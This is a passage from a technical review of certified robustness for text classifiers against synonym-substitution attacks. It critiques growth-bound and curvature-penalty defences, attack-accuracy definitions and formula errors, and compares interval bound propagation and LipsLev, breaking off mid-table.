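The separate dictionaries, WordNet and HowNet, may also offer words outside the substitution set A(x). An attack accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy over A(x) only if the attack stays inside that set.

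These dictionaries make the test more realistic in one respect, because a real attacker isn't limited to the defender's list of synonyms. The experiments show resistance to substitutes that weren't used in training, which is different from what a certificate guarantees.

### Which texts the percentages count

The 2025 paper doesn't specify whether its attack accuracies count all sampled texts or only those the network labelled correctly before the attack. Bouri and colleagues' 2026 formula counts only the latter, and they apply it to a table that includes the 2025 growth bound figures unchanged.

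The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. If the 2025 figures follow the 2026 formula, comparing them with an accuracy over all texts requires multiplying them by the accuracy on unaltered texts.

| BiLSTM with growth bound penalty | PWWS | GA | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, as published | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| IMDB, converted to all texts | 68.8 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| Yahoo!, as published | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
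| Yahoo!, converted to all texts | 48.9 | 48.9 | 50.1 |

After this conversion, growth bounds would match ASCC at 75.5% under PSO on IMDB and fall behind it everywhere else in the table, by about 12 to 13 points on Yahoo! Answers.

The rivals' figures almost certainly count all sampled texts. Yang, Wang and He report that the BiLSTM trained with interval bound propagation on Yahoo! Answers has an accuracy of 54.3% on unaltered questions and 47.3% under the PWWS attack. If the second figure counted only questions that the network had labelled correctly before the attack, the attack would have succeeded on more than half of them. That is hard to believe of a network trained for provable robustness, when other figures in the same table are so close to the unaltered accuracy.

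The 2025 paper reports "prediction accuracy under specific adversarial attack methods", which suggests that its own figures also count all the texts. The published code may show whether they do. Either way, the penalty raises the BiLSTM's accuracy under attack on IMDB from almost zero to more than two thirds.

### Flat gradients and flat scores

An attack can also fail because the gradients don't guide its search to the harmful texts that exist, which researchers call gradient masking. In the earlier example, the two words are at −0.25 and 0.25 and the output is tanh(20x). The slope at each word is 0.004, so an attack that relies on gradients would estimate that replacing one word with the other changes the output by 0.002, when the actual change is 2.

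This mistake would not affect any of the four attacks. They query the classifier by running it on altered texts and comparing the outputs, so they would detect the full change of 2 immediately. The high attack accuracies therefore can't simply be due to gradients that vanish at the original text.

A query-based attack rarely changes the label with one word swap, so it keeps the swaps that lower the correct class's probability and adds more. If that probability barely changes until the last necessary swap, the attack has no way to separate useful swaps from useless ones.

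Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how strong this effect can be. They took a transformer that classifies film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset and divided its logits by a small constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. This raised its average confidence on unaltered texts from 97.1% to 99.98% but changed none of its labels, so the same altered texts still fool it. Yet its accuracy under attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3% with PWWS, and from 17.8% to 54.4% with TextFooler.

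Rounding can make the problem worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class softmax returns a probability of exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. A swap that reduces the margin from 40 to 25 brings the text closer to being misclassified, but the probability the attack uses is 1 both before and after the swap.

This can happen without anyone adjusting the temperature. Raina and colleagues found that normalising the gradients during otherwise normal training also produced an average confidence of 99.96% and raised accuracy under the PWWS attack to 53.0%. Most of these gains disappeared when they recalibrated the models, so they recommend adjusting the temperature at test time in every robustness evaluation.

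The growth bound penalty could have a similar side effect, because it applies only up to the features and doesn't keep the classification head from growing. Whether it does is unknown, since Bouri and Saoud don't report their networks' confidence or vary the temperature. The rise from 0.2% to 76.8% under PWWS is larger than any that Raina and colleagues produced through overconfidence. This suggests that overconfidence isn't the whole explanation, though the models and texts differ.

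Bouri and Saoud explain their results by saying that attacks "face significant difficulty in identifying effective perturbations". Attacks would have this difficulty whether the network had no harmful variants or had some that were hard to find.

### A fair test

A better attack would choose swaps only from the substitution set and rank them by margin instead of probability. The margin doesn't saturate, so it still changes measurably from swap to swap when the classifier is extremely confident. Changing the temperature multiplies all margins by the same number, so the order of the candidate swaps stays the same.

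The attack behind ATFL fixes a list of synonyms for each word of the original text in advance and computes the gradient of the loss once per step. It estimates how much each synonym would raise the loss by multiplying the change in the word's vector by the gradient. It then makes the swap with the highest estimate, and keeps making swaps this way until the label changes or it has replaced 25% of the words. Adapting the attack to growth bounds would mean replacing the loss with the margin and using the same synonyms that the certificate covers.

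The attack should run the classifier on the candidates rather than rely on gradients alone, because the penalty is designed to flatten the gradients. A 200-word review with eight synonyms per word has 1,600 single swaps. Trying them all and keeping the best, for up to 40 rounds, takes at most 64,000 runs per review, or 64 million for 1,000 reviews. At Bouri and Saoud's training speed, this would take about 18 hours for the BiLSTM and an hour and a half for the convolutional network.

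A search that always takes the best single swap can miss combinations in which no swap helps by itself. Starting the search from several random variants, or from altered texts that fool a normally trained network, would reduce this risk. The altered texts would be useful because some of them may fool the penalised network too.

The result would be a proper upper bound on worst-case accuracy for the substitution set. If accuracy under attack stayed near 77%, the case for the penalty would be much stronger. If it fell to 30%, most of the apparent robustness would have been due to weak attacks in the original experiments.

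### Later papers

No independent replication appears to have been published. The 2026 extension by Bouri and colleagues uses growth bounds as a baseline, but it reprints all 16 of the 2025 figures for the BiLSTM and the convolutional network, so it adds no new evidence about the original method. The reprinted figures are also an imperfect baseline for the new convolutional network, because it uses tanh where the old one used ReLU.

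In March 2026, the same three researchers also published *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a defence for transformers that bounds the derivatives of BERT's attention layers and penalises those bounds during training. They report 85.3% accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack and call it the highest. Their table omits the 90.6% that Bouri and Saoud had published eight months earlier, and they don't cite that paper. They give no reason, so the omission doesn't show that the earlier figure was wrong, but they missed a chance to confirm it.

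The twelve other models that appear in both tables have the same accuracies on unaltered reviews in each, and ten of them also have the same accuracies under attack. The other two are InfoBERT, with 19.0% under attack in 2025 and 29.2% in 2026, and SAFER, with 9.5% and 39.5%. SAFER's 2025 figure is lower than that of the undefended BERT and may be missing its first digit. Neither correction would change which defence ranks first, but both raise a rival's accuracy under attack.

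## Adding a bound on second derivatives

A growth bound matrix limits a network's slopes, but not how quickly those slopes change from one input to the next. In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues added limits on this change, which is called curvature. The guarantee they state is looser than the old one, though they describe it as tighter. They also report that the addition raises accuracy under attack by up to 23.4 percentage points, but the rise may come from counting different texts.

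### The tensor and its inequality

A second derivative measures how fast a slope changes. Each output has one for every pair of input coordinates j and k, which gives the rate at which the slope along j changes as coordinate k changes. The smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) is a table T with three indices such that

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ(x)| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every output i, all coordinates j and k, and every x in X.

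In the toy classifier, F₁ = a² + 3b has slope 2a with respect to a. This slope changes at rate 2 as a changes, and every other second derivative of F₁ is zero. F₂ = ab has slope b with respect to a and slope a with respect to b. The first slope changes at rate 1 as b changes, and the second changes at rate 1 as a changes.

Bouri and colleagues prove the inequality

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

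The proof starts from Taylor's theorem. For a twice differentiable function, there is a point ξ on the line from x to x′ with

Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ(x) · δⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ ∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ(ξ) · δⱼδₖ.

The linear part uses the slopes at the original text, and the quadratic part corrects for how those slopes change as the input moves away from it. Bouri and colleagues then take absolute values and replace the slopes with entries of M and the second derivatives with entries of T.

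### Why the new bound is looser

The linear sum with M already bounds the whole change (Proposition 1 of the 2025 paper). The quadratic sum is never negative, so adding it can only raise the limit.

Replacing the slopes at the original text with M removes the possible gain. One backward pass through the network computes these slopes exactly, so the proof doesn't need to bound them. If the proof keeps them, the change in Fᵢ lies within ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ| of the linear estimate Σⱼ ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ(x) · δⱼ. This local version can be much tighter, as it is for the toy classifier when its input moves from (1, 2) to (3, 1).

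| | True change | Limit from M alone | Limit from M and T | Range from the local version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 5 | 15 | 19 | −3 to 5 |
| F₂ | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 to 5 |

For F₁, the slopes at (1, 2) are 2 and 3, so the linear estimate is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1. The quadratic part can add or subtract at most ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. The local version also keeps the signs of the slopes, which M discards.

### Tanh at x = 2

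Tanh has a slope of 1 at x = 0 but only 0.071 at x = 2. Its second derivative has an absolute value of at most 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. Suppose the input starts at 2 and can move by up to 0.3 in either direction.

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| M for all inputs | 0.300 |
| M and T for all inputs, as published | 0.335 |
| Slope at 2, with T for all inputs | 0.056 |
| M for inputs between 1.7 and 2.3 | 0.038 |
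| Slope at 2, with T for inputs between 1.7 and 2.3 | 0.032 |

The true change is 0.029 for a downward shift and 0.016 for an upward one. The local version gives a bound more than five times tighter than M computed over all inputs. M computed on the small interval gives an even tighter bound, unless the local version also uses that interval for T. Narrowing the domain therefore tightens the bound here at least as much as adding second derivatives does.

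The advantage of the local version also shrinks as the shift grows, because its limit includes a quadratic term. For a shift of size d, the local limit is 0.071d + 0.385d², while the limit from using M for all inputs is d. The two are equal at about d = 2.4, and M alone is better for larger shifts.

### Curvature certificates for images

Researchers working on images had already used the local version. In Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, the certificate comes from the gradient at the image and a constant L that limits how fast the gradient changes. If the margin is m and its gradient has length g, a shift of length r lowers the margin by at most gr + ½Lr². Setting this equal to m gives the distance within which the label is safe:

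r = (√(g² + 2Lm) − g) / L.

Entesari and colleagues prove that if L is small enough, this distance is at least as large as the one from a Lipschitz constant. They also replace both constants with "anchored" ones, which compare the given input with every other input instead of comparing every pair of inputs. For tanh, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant anchored at x = 2 is 0.582.

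An example with tanh(x) as the margin shows how much each change helps. The label changes when x reaches zero. At x = 2, the true safe distance is 2 and the margin is 0.964.

| Information used | Constants for all pairs | Constants anchored at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| Gradient at x = 2 and curvature | 1.49 | 1.83 |

Curvature helps in both columns, but anchoring the Lipschitz constant helps more than adding ordinary curvature does.

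Training can make such certificates useful for small networks. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) penalised an upper bound on the curvature of handwritten-digit classifiers during training. Certified accuracy reached 69.79% with two layers, 57.78% with three and 53.19% with four. Methods based on interval bound propagation reached about 45% in each case. Without the penalty, deep networks can have such large curvature bounds that the certificates become very small.

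Singla and Feizi computed certificates and reported how many test images had one. Bouri and colleagues call their results "certified robust accuracy", but the figures come from attacks, as they did in 2025.

### From a local bound to a certificate for text

To produce a certificate, the local version has to bound the margin instead of each feature separately. The gradient of the margin at the original text includes the classification head's weights, so effects that cancel between features also cancel in the linear estimate. In the earlier example of two features that cancel, M gave a combined sensitivity of 2, while the gradient would give the correct value of zero.

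The linear estimate still adds up word by word, but the quadratic term contains a product for each pair of changed words. The best substitute at one position can therefore depend on the substitutes at the others. A slightly looser bound restores the word-by-word search. If rₖ is the largest shift that any permitted synonym causes in coordinate k, then

½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ| ≤ ½ Σⱼ |δⱼ| · (Σₖ Tⱼₖ rₖ),

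where Tⱼₖ now limits the second derivatives of the margin. The sums in brackets are the same for every variant, so the search needs no more evaluations than before. The quadratic term remains a problem for long texts, since doubling the number of equal swaps makes it four times as large.

### The convolutional formula

For a 200-word review and 384 features, T has about 1.4 trillion entries. A program doesn't have to store them, because each one is a product:

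Tᵢⱼₖ = Mᵢⱼ · Mᵢₖ · 0.77.

The factor 0.77 comes from tanh, which replaces the ReLU of the 2025 network. The formula follows from the chain rule. A filter's score is linear in the word vectors, so all the curvature comes from the activation function, and each coordinate contributes its filter weight once.

The formula also shows that T contains no information about the filters beyond what is in M. If M alone limits a feature's change to s, the published inequality gives a limit of s + 0.385s². With s = 4, the limit rises from 4 to 10.2, although a tanh feature lies between −1 and 1 and so can't change by more than 2.

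The new training loss has three parts:

L = L_ce + β · L_M + γ · L_T.

L_ce is the cross-entropy, and L_M and L_T penalise the entries of M and T respectively. In tests on IMDB under the PWWS attack, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 worked best for both the BiLSTM and the convolutional network.

If L_T is the sum of the entries of T, it penalises the same filter weights as L_M, but much more strongly. For one filter whose entries in M add up to R, the entries of T add up to 0.77R², so raising any single entry of M increases L_T at the rate 1.54R. In the convolutional network that Bouri and Saoud trained with their penalty, R averaged about 10. At that value, the second-order term adds 0.3 × 1.54 × 10 = 4.6 to the derivative of the loss, compared with 0.1 from the first-order term.

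For this network, then, the extension may act as a first-order penalty that is nearly fifty times stronger and weakens as the filters shrink. Raising β alone would test this, but Bouri and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for the convolutional network and varied only γ. Their tuning study therefore doesn't separate the effect of penalizing curvature from the effect of a stronger penalty on the same weights.

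### Max-pooling and missing curvature

Taylor's theorem requires a twice differentiable function, and the convolutional network isn't one. Tanh is smooth, but the network's slopes can jump where max-pooling switches from one window to another. Bouri and colleagues derive T for inputs around which max-pooling selects the same window. They then take the largest weights over all possible windows, but this doesn't account for the jumps.

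For example, suppose a feature is the larger of tanh(v₁) and tanh(v₂), and a swap raises v₂ from 0 to 0.5 while v₁ stays at 0.01. At the original text, tanh(v₁) is larger, so the slope with respect to v₂ is zero. The local version therefore bounds the change at ½ × 0.77 × 0.5² = 0.096. But tanh(v₂) becomes the larger value after the swap, and the feature rises by 0.45.

The published inequality still holds in this example, with a limit of 0.60, because its linear term, 0.5, is already at least as large as the change. That term remains valid despite the kinks, for the reasons given earlier for Lipschitz functions. So the published bound is correct for the paper's convolutional network, but it is no better than the bound from M alone. The local version could be tighter, but it isn't valid for this network.

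One repair for the local version is to bound each window's value separately and combine the bounds, as interval bound propagation does. For a single tanh layer, however, this makes second derivatives unnecessary. Each window's score is linear and tanh always increases, so the lowest and highest scores give the exact range of the window's value. The other repair is to replace max-pooling with average pooling, which has no kinks. Bouri and colleagues recommend smooth activations and average pooling in their discussion of limitations, but their experiments use max-pooling.

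The problem is worse with ReLU because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so T would be zero and the penalty would have no effect. The local version would predict no change when an input moves from −1 to 1, although the output rises from 0 to 1. Singla and Feizi likewise say that their curvature bounds don't hold for ReLU networks.

A linear state space layer has no curvature, so the new term has nothing to penalise. In a deep S4 model, only the nonlinear steps between layers have curvature. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that linear dynamics make the penalty ineffective, and they don't test S4.

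### The LSTM formulas

The LSTM cell is smooth, so Taylor's theorem applies. Its tensor has 64 outputs and 428 inputs, which makes about 11.7 million entries in each reading direction. To write the second derivatives compactly, let o be a unit's output gate and c its new cell state. The subscripts j and k mark derivatives with respect to the inputs xⱼ and xₖ. Bouri and colleagues' general formula, which applies the product and chain rules to hₜ = o · tanh(c), is then

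∂²hₜ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ = oⱼₖ tanh(c) + (oⱼcₖ + oₖcⱼ) tanh′(c) + o tanh″(c) cⱼcₖ + o tanh′(c) cⱼₖ.

T is split into six blocks, depending on whether each of the two inputs belongs to the word vector, the old hidden state or the old cell state. The calculation bounds the gates and their derivatives over intervals, as for M. It uses a range of ±1/6 for the second derivative of the sigmoid and ±4/3 for that of tanh. The true extremes are ±0.096 and ±0.77, so both ranges are wider than necessary, but the bound is still valid.

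The printed formulas for the mixed blocks are not safe, because they leave out terms of the general formula:

- The block for a word coordinate and an old hidden state omits oⱼₖ tanh(c). If c is large, tanh is almost flat and its derivatives are close to zero, so the omitted term can be nearly the whole second derivative.
- The block for a word coordinate and an old cell state omits oⱼcₖ tanh′(c). The output gate doesn't depend on the old cell state, so the other terms with derivatives of o vanish, but this one remains.
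- The block for an old hidden state and an old cell state has the same omission.

The formula for cⱼₖ also omits a term. The new cell state contains the forget gate times the old cell state, so its mixed derivative with respect to a word coordinate and the old cell state is θ_f · σ′(T_f), but the printed formula gives zero.

In the one-unit cell from earlier, when the word and both old states are zero, the second derivative of hₜ with respect to the word and the old cell state is 0.25. Half of this comes from the omitted term oⱼcₖ tanh′(c) and half from cⱼₖ. The printed formulas give zero at this point, so on a small enough box around it they would give a tensor entry far below the true value.

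None of these errors can make the published inequality false, because M alone bounds the change, so the inequality holds for any nonnegative T. In the local version, however, they could lead to a false certificate. A program that follows the general formula and differentiates the cell state correctly would avoid these errors.

As in the 2025 work, the calculation covers only the last cell in each direction. Entesari and colleagues give a rule for combining steps that one could adapt to a whole sentence. When one function is applied after another, the curvature of the combination is at most the inner function's curvature times the outer function's slope, plus the outer function's curvature times the square of the inner function's slope. Because of this square, the curvature bound grows even faster with text length than the slope bound. If each LSTM step has a slope of 1.1 and a curvature of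 τ, the slope bound after 200 steps is about 2 × 10⁸, and the curvature bound is about 3 × 10¹⁷ τ.

### What the attack accuracies count

Bouri and colleagues tested a BiLSTM and a convolutional network on the same two datasets as in 2025, again with the PWWS, GA and PSO attacks. They measured accuracy under attack only on texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack, 1,000 for each dataset. This is why the convolutional network scores 63.3% on unaltered Yahoo! questions but 90.7% under PSO.

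A model can score higher on this measure by sacrificing accuracy on difficult texts. For example, a classifier that assigned every Yahoo! question to the same topic would score 100%, although it would label only about one question in ten correctly.

Multiplying such a figure by the accuracy on unaltered texts again converts it into a share of all texts. With an accuracy of 90.7%, the result is 0.633 × 90.7% = 57.4%, assuming the 1,000 texts are a random sample of those the model labels correctly. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) uses the same relation when it defines an attack's success rate as the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

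The first-order method's published figure for the same case is 67.3%. If that figure counts all sampled texts, the reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of 9.9 points. The next table compares the two methods in all twelve cases, in percent. Its last column shows what the first-order figures would be if they also counted only texts labelled correctly before the attack.

| Model, dataset and attack | Both penalties, as published | Both penalties, all texts | First-order penalty, as published | First-order penalty, if converted |
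|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB, PWWS | 80.3 | 63.8 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| Convolutional, IMDB, GA | 83.0 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 69.1 |
| Convolutional, IMDB, PSO | 92.3 | 73.3 | 84.3 | 76.0 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB, PWWS | 86.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB, GA | 85.6 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB, PSO | 92.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 | 75.5 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo!, PWWS | 88.6 | 56.1 | 66.2 | 48.2 |
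| Convolutional, Yahoo!, GA | 89.0 | 56.3 | 66.1 | 48.1 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo!, PSO | 90.7 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 49.0 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo!, PWWS | 88.0 | 58.4 | 67.0 | 48.9 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo!, GA | 87.5 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 48.9 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo!, PSO | 89.8 | 59.6 | 68.6 | 50.1 |

If the 2025 figures count all sampled texts, the second-order penalty makes the result worse in all twelve cases. The drop is 0.7 to 2.6 points for the BiLSTM on IMDB, which could be chance, and 8.6 to 12.5 points in the other cases. If the 2025 figures count only texts labelled correctly beforehand, the penalty improves the result by 6 to 10 points in nine cases. It still makes the result worse in all three cases for the convolutional network on IMDB.

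The wording of the 2025 paper favours the first reading. Bouri and Saoud describe "1000 randomly sampled test instances" and don't mention filtering for correct labels. Their definition of attack accuracy also matches, word for word, the one in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compares defences.

Li and colleagues' figures indicate that their attack accuracy counts all texts. For BERT on a dataset of news articles, attack accuracy under TextFooler is 19.1% and the attack's success rate is 79.6%. If both counted only texts that BERT labelled correctly before the attack, they would add up to 100%, but they add up to 98.7%. The gap fits an attack accuracy that counts all texts and a success rate that leaves out those BERT had already got wrong. However, the 2026 table, which lists the 2025 figures under the new definition, suggests that the measure does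 not count all texts.

### Accuracy on unaltered texts

Accuracy on unaltered texts doesn't depend on this question, and it falls in all four pairings of network and dataset.

| Model and dataset | First-order penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2 | 79.4 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! | 73.0 | 66.4 |

Bouri and colleagues call the new accuracies competitive, which is fair only for the BiLSTM on IMDB. The convolutional network loses about ten points on each dataset. A much stronger penalty on its filter weights would explain this, although the change from ReLU to tanh may also contribute.

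For the convolutional network under PWWS, the paper gives gains of 5.7 points on IMDB and 15.8 on Yahoo! Answers, but the accuracies in the same table differ by 4.0 and 22.4 points. Both printed gains would be correct for an accuracy of 82.0%, so the table may mix results from different runs.

Bouri and colleagues suggest that limiting curvature helps most against PSO, because second derivatives describe how swaps interact and PSO searches for combinations of swaps. Their BiLSTM results don't show this pattern. On IMDB, the published gain is 8.1 points under PSO but 9.3 under PWWS, which replaces words one at a time. On Yahoo! Answers, the gains under the three attacks are within 0.7 points of each other.

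In the convolutional network, second derivatives describe only interactions between words in the same winning window. Words further apart interact by changing which window wins. These changes occur at kinks, where the second derivatives don't exist.

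## Other certificates for changed text

Nobody has published a certified accuracy for growth bounds, but researchers have computed other certificates for changed texts since 2019. Interval bound propagation bounds the values inside the network rather than its gradients. LipsLev, a method from 2025, uses Lipschitz constants to certify texts against typing errors. Randomised smoothing classifies randomly changed copies of a text and takes a majority vote over the predictions.

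### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues put a box around the vectors of each word and its permitted synonyms. They then calculate a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a linear unit computes z = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + b, and each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Then z lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = Σⱼ aⱼ (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + b

r = Σⱼ |aⱼ| (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2.

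ReLU never decreases, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). For example, if x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, and ReLU turns this range into 0 to 3. An LSTM also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the text. The limits of each product are the smallest and largest of the four products of the two numbers' limits. A text has a certificate if the lowest possible margin is above zero.

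Normally trained networks almost never pass this test, so Jia and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss that the intervals allow. They start with small boxes and gradually expand them. Using full-sized boxes from the start reduced the LSTM's certified accuracy on development data from 62.5% to 43.7%. They also train an extra layer that transforms each GloVe vector before they build the box. Without it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2%.

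They tested the method on IMDB and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In SNLI, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 68.9 | 70.5 |
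| IMDB, LSTM | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention | 72.4 | 73.7 |

The LSTM certificates cover every word of a review, which the growth bound matrix for a single cell can't do. A certifiable LSTM can also retain information from early words. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues trained one to detect whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy on sequences of up to ten words.

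Training for these guarantees lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB texts from 89% to 81%. It also encourages models to rely on words that have no permitted substitutes, since no attack can change them. To limit this, Jia and colleagues delete all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from which they draw synonyms. Nearly half of the words in that vocabulary have no synonyms either, so some of the incentive remains.

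### Certificates for a limited number of swaps

A box around every word allows all words to change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead certifies texts against a fixed number of typos or synonym swaps. For three typos, the method takes each variant with one typo and triples its shift from the original text. The average of three such points is a text with three typos, so the smallest convex set containing these points and the original covers every text with up to three. The method computes the first layer's bounds from the corners of this set alone, then uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

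Their experiments include an exhaustive check of every permitted variant, which is rare in this field. They allowed up to three typos per sentence in short film reviews, where each typo replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A network they trained on attacked texts kept 74.9% accuracy under attack, but only 25.8% in the exhaustive check. The network trained with intervals scored 73.1% in both. For that network, interval certificates covered a similar share of texts to the exhaustive check and needed only two passes through the network per text, while the exhaustive check needed up to 1,436,026 passes for one sentence.

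The interval method that Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni presented in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) could not handle recurrent networks, because it required a linear or convolutional first layer. In 2021 they introduced ARC, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists among the certificates for recurrent networks. For each position in the text and each number of changes so far, ARC keeps one box that contains all the states the LSTM could have reached. It computes each box from earlier ones, so it does not need a separate run for every altered text. Because ARC tracks the number of words read, it can also cover changes that alter a text's length, such as duplicating a word or removing a very common one.

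### When intervals are tighter and when derivatives are

For a linear layer, the interval rule and Proposition 1 give the same answer, because the half-width r is found by multiplying each input's largest shift by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. The methods differ once a network has several layers or a nonlinear step.

For relu(x − 1) with x between 0 and 0.5, the number inside the ReLU lies between −1 and −0.5, so the interval rule gives an output of exactly 0. A growth bound for all real inputs has to use the slope 1, so it allows a change of 0.5. A growth bound computed only for x between 0 and 0.5 would also allow no change.

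Derivatives give tighter bounds than intervals when effects cancel between layers. Let h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with output F = h₁ + h₂. If each input can shift by up to r, h₁ and h₂ can each shift by up to 2r, so the interval rule allows F to shift by 4r. But F = 2x₁, so its Jacobian is (2, 0), which gives the correct limit of 2r. Multiplying the growth bound matrices of the two layers would give 4r again, because this also discards the signs before combining the layers.

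The one-unit LSTM cell shows both effects. On the domain used earlier, the true range of its new hidden state is 0 to 0.48.

| Method | Range of the new hidden state |
|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 0.48 |
| Interval bound propagation | 0 to 0.49 |
| Growth bound matrix, from the centre of the domain | −0.29 to 0.75 |

Intervals are almost exact here, while the growth bounds apply the worst slope across the whole domain. But the growth bound is tighter if only v changes, and only by a tiny amount ε from the centre. It allows a change of about 0.47ε, which is correct, while intervals allow about 0.55ε. Raising v opens the forget gate and closes the input gate, and the interval rule treats these opposite effects as if both could raise the cell state.

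For a single feature of the convolutional text classifier, interval bounds are never looser than the bound in Proposition 1 on the same box. Growth bounds may still bound the margin more tightly when few words have synonyms, because the word-by-word search uses the actual synonyms rather than a box around them.

Intervals also become looser as a network gets deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports no usable result for interval bound propagation with BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

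### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

Growth bounds and ordinary intervals can't cover insertions or deletions, because they compare texts of the same length. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers both for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. Its method, LipsLev, is closer to growth bounds than any other method that has produced certificates for text.

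The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It is defined only for characters, but inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors, so LipsLev uses the ERP distance, an existing measure for sequences of numbers or vectors. Zero vectors can be inserted anywhere in either sequence until the lengths match, and the distance is the smallest sum of differences between paired vectors that any choice of insertions gives. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2) are at distance 1, because inserting a zero in the middle of the shorter sequence gives (3, 0, 2), which differs from (3, 1, 2) by 1 in the second position only. Adding the zero at the end would give a sum of 3.

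The classifier looks up a vector for each character, applies one or more convolutional layers with ReLU, adds up the results over all positions and computes the logits. With Euclidean lengths, each part has a simple constant:

- One edit moves the sequence of character vectors by at most E, the larger of the longest vector and the largest distance between two vectors. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a replacement exchanges one for another.
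- A convolutional layer has one weight matrix for each place in its window. Every character passes through each of these matrices once as the window slides along, so the layer's constant K is the sum of their operator norms.
- ReLU and the sum over positions have constant 1.
- For the margin between classes y and k, the head's constant is the length of the difference between their weight vectors, ‖w_y − w_k‖.

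For a network with one convolutional layer, an edit can therefore change the margin by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_k‖ · K · E.

With more layers, G contains the product of their constants. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the margin divided by G, rounded down. If E = 2, K = 1 and the head's constant is 1.5, then G = 3, and a margin of 7 certifies the text against any two edits.

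Summing the results over positions also avoids the problem that max-pooling causes for growth bounds. Every changed window then contributes to the feature, so a bound that sums over all the changes is less loose.

### Fixing the constant instead of penalising it

For training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, so a margin of 2.3 is enough to certify two edits. Shrinking the features and enlarging the head can't make the network appear robust, because both have a fixed scale.

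They compared this with adding the constant G to the loss, which resembles the growth bound penalty except that G includes the head. The results below are for SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Training | Constant G | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty of weight 0.01 | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
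| Penalty of weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Constant fixed at 1 | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

The weaker penalty cut the constant by 93%, but only about one text in a thousand was certified. The stronger penalty produced a network barely more accurate than giving every sentence the same label, which would score 55.7%. A large reduction in a sensitivity bound can therefore still leave nearly every text uncertified. This could also happen with growth bounds, although the networks and bounds here are different.

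Brau and colleagues explain that a tighter estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself produce large certificates, because training also has to move the decision boundary away from the data.

### How many texts LipsLev certifies

On AG-News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, LipsLev reached a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. The next table gives results in percent for networks with one convolutional layer, using Euclidean lengths. The Fake-News row covers only 50 texts.

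| Dataset | Unaltered texts | Exhaustive check, one edit | Intervals, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
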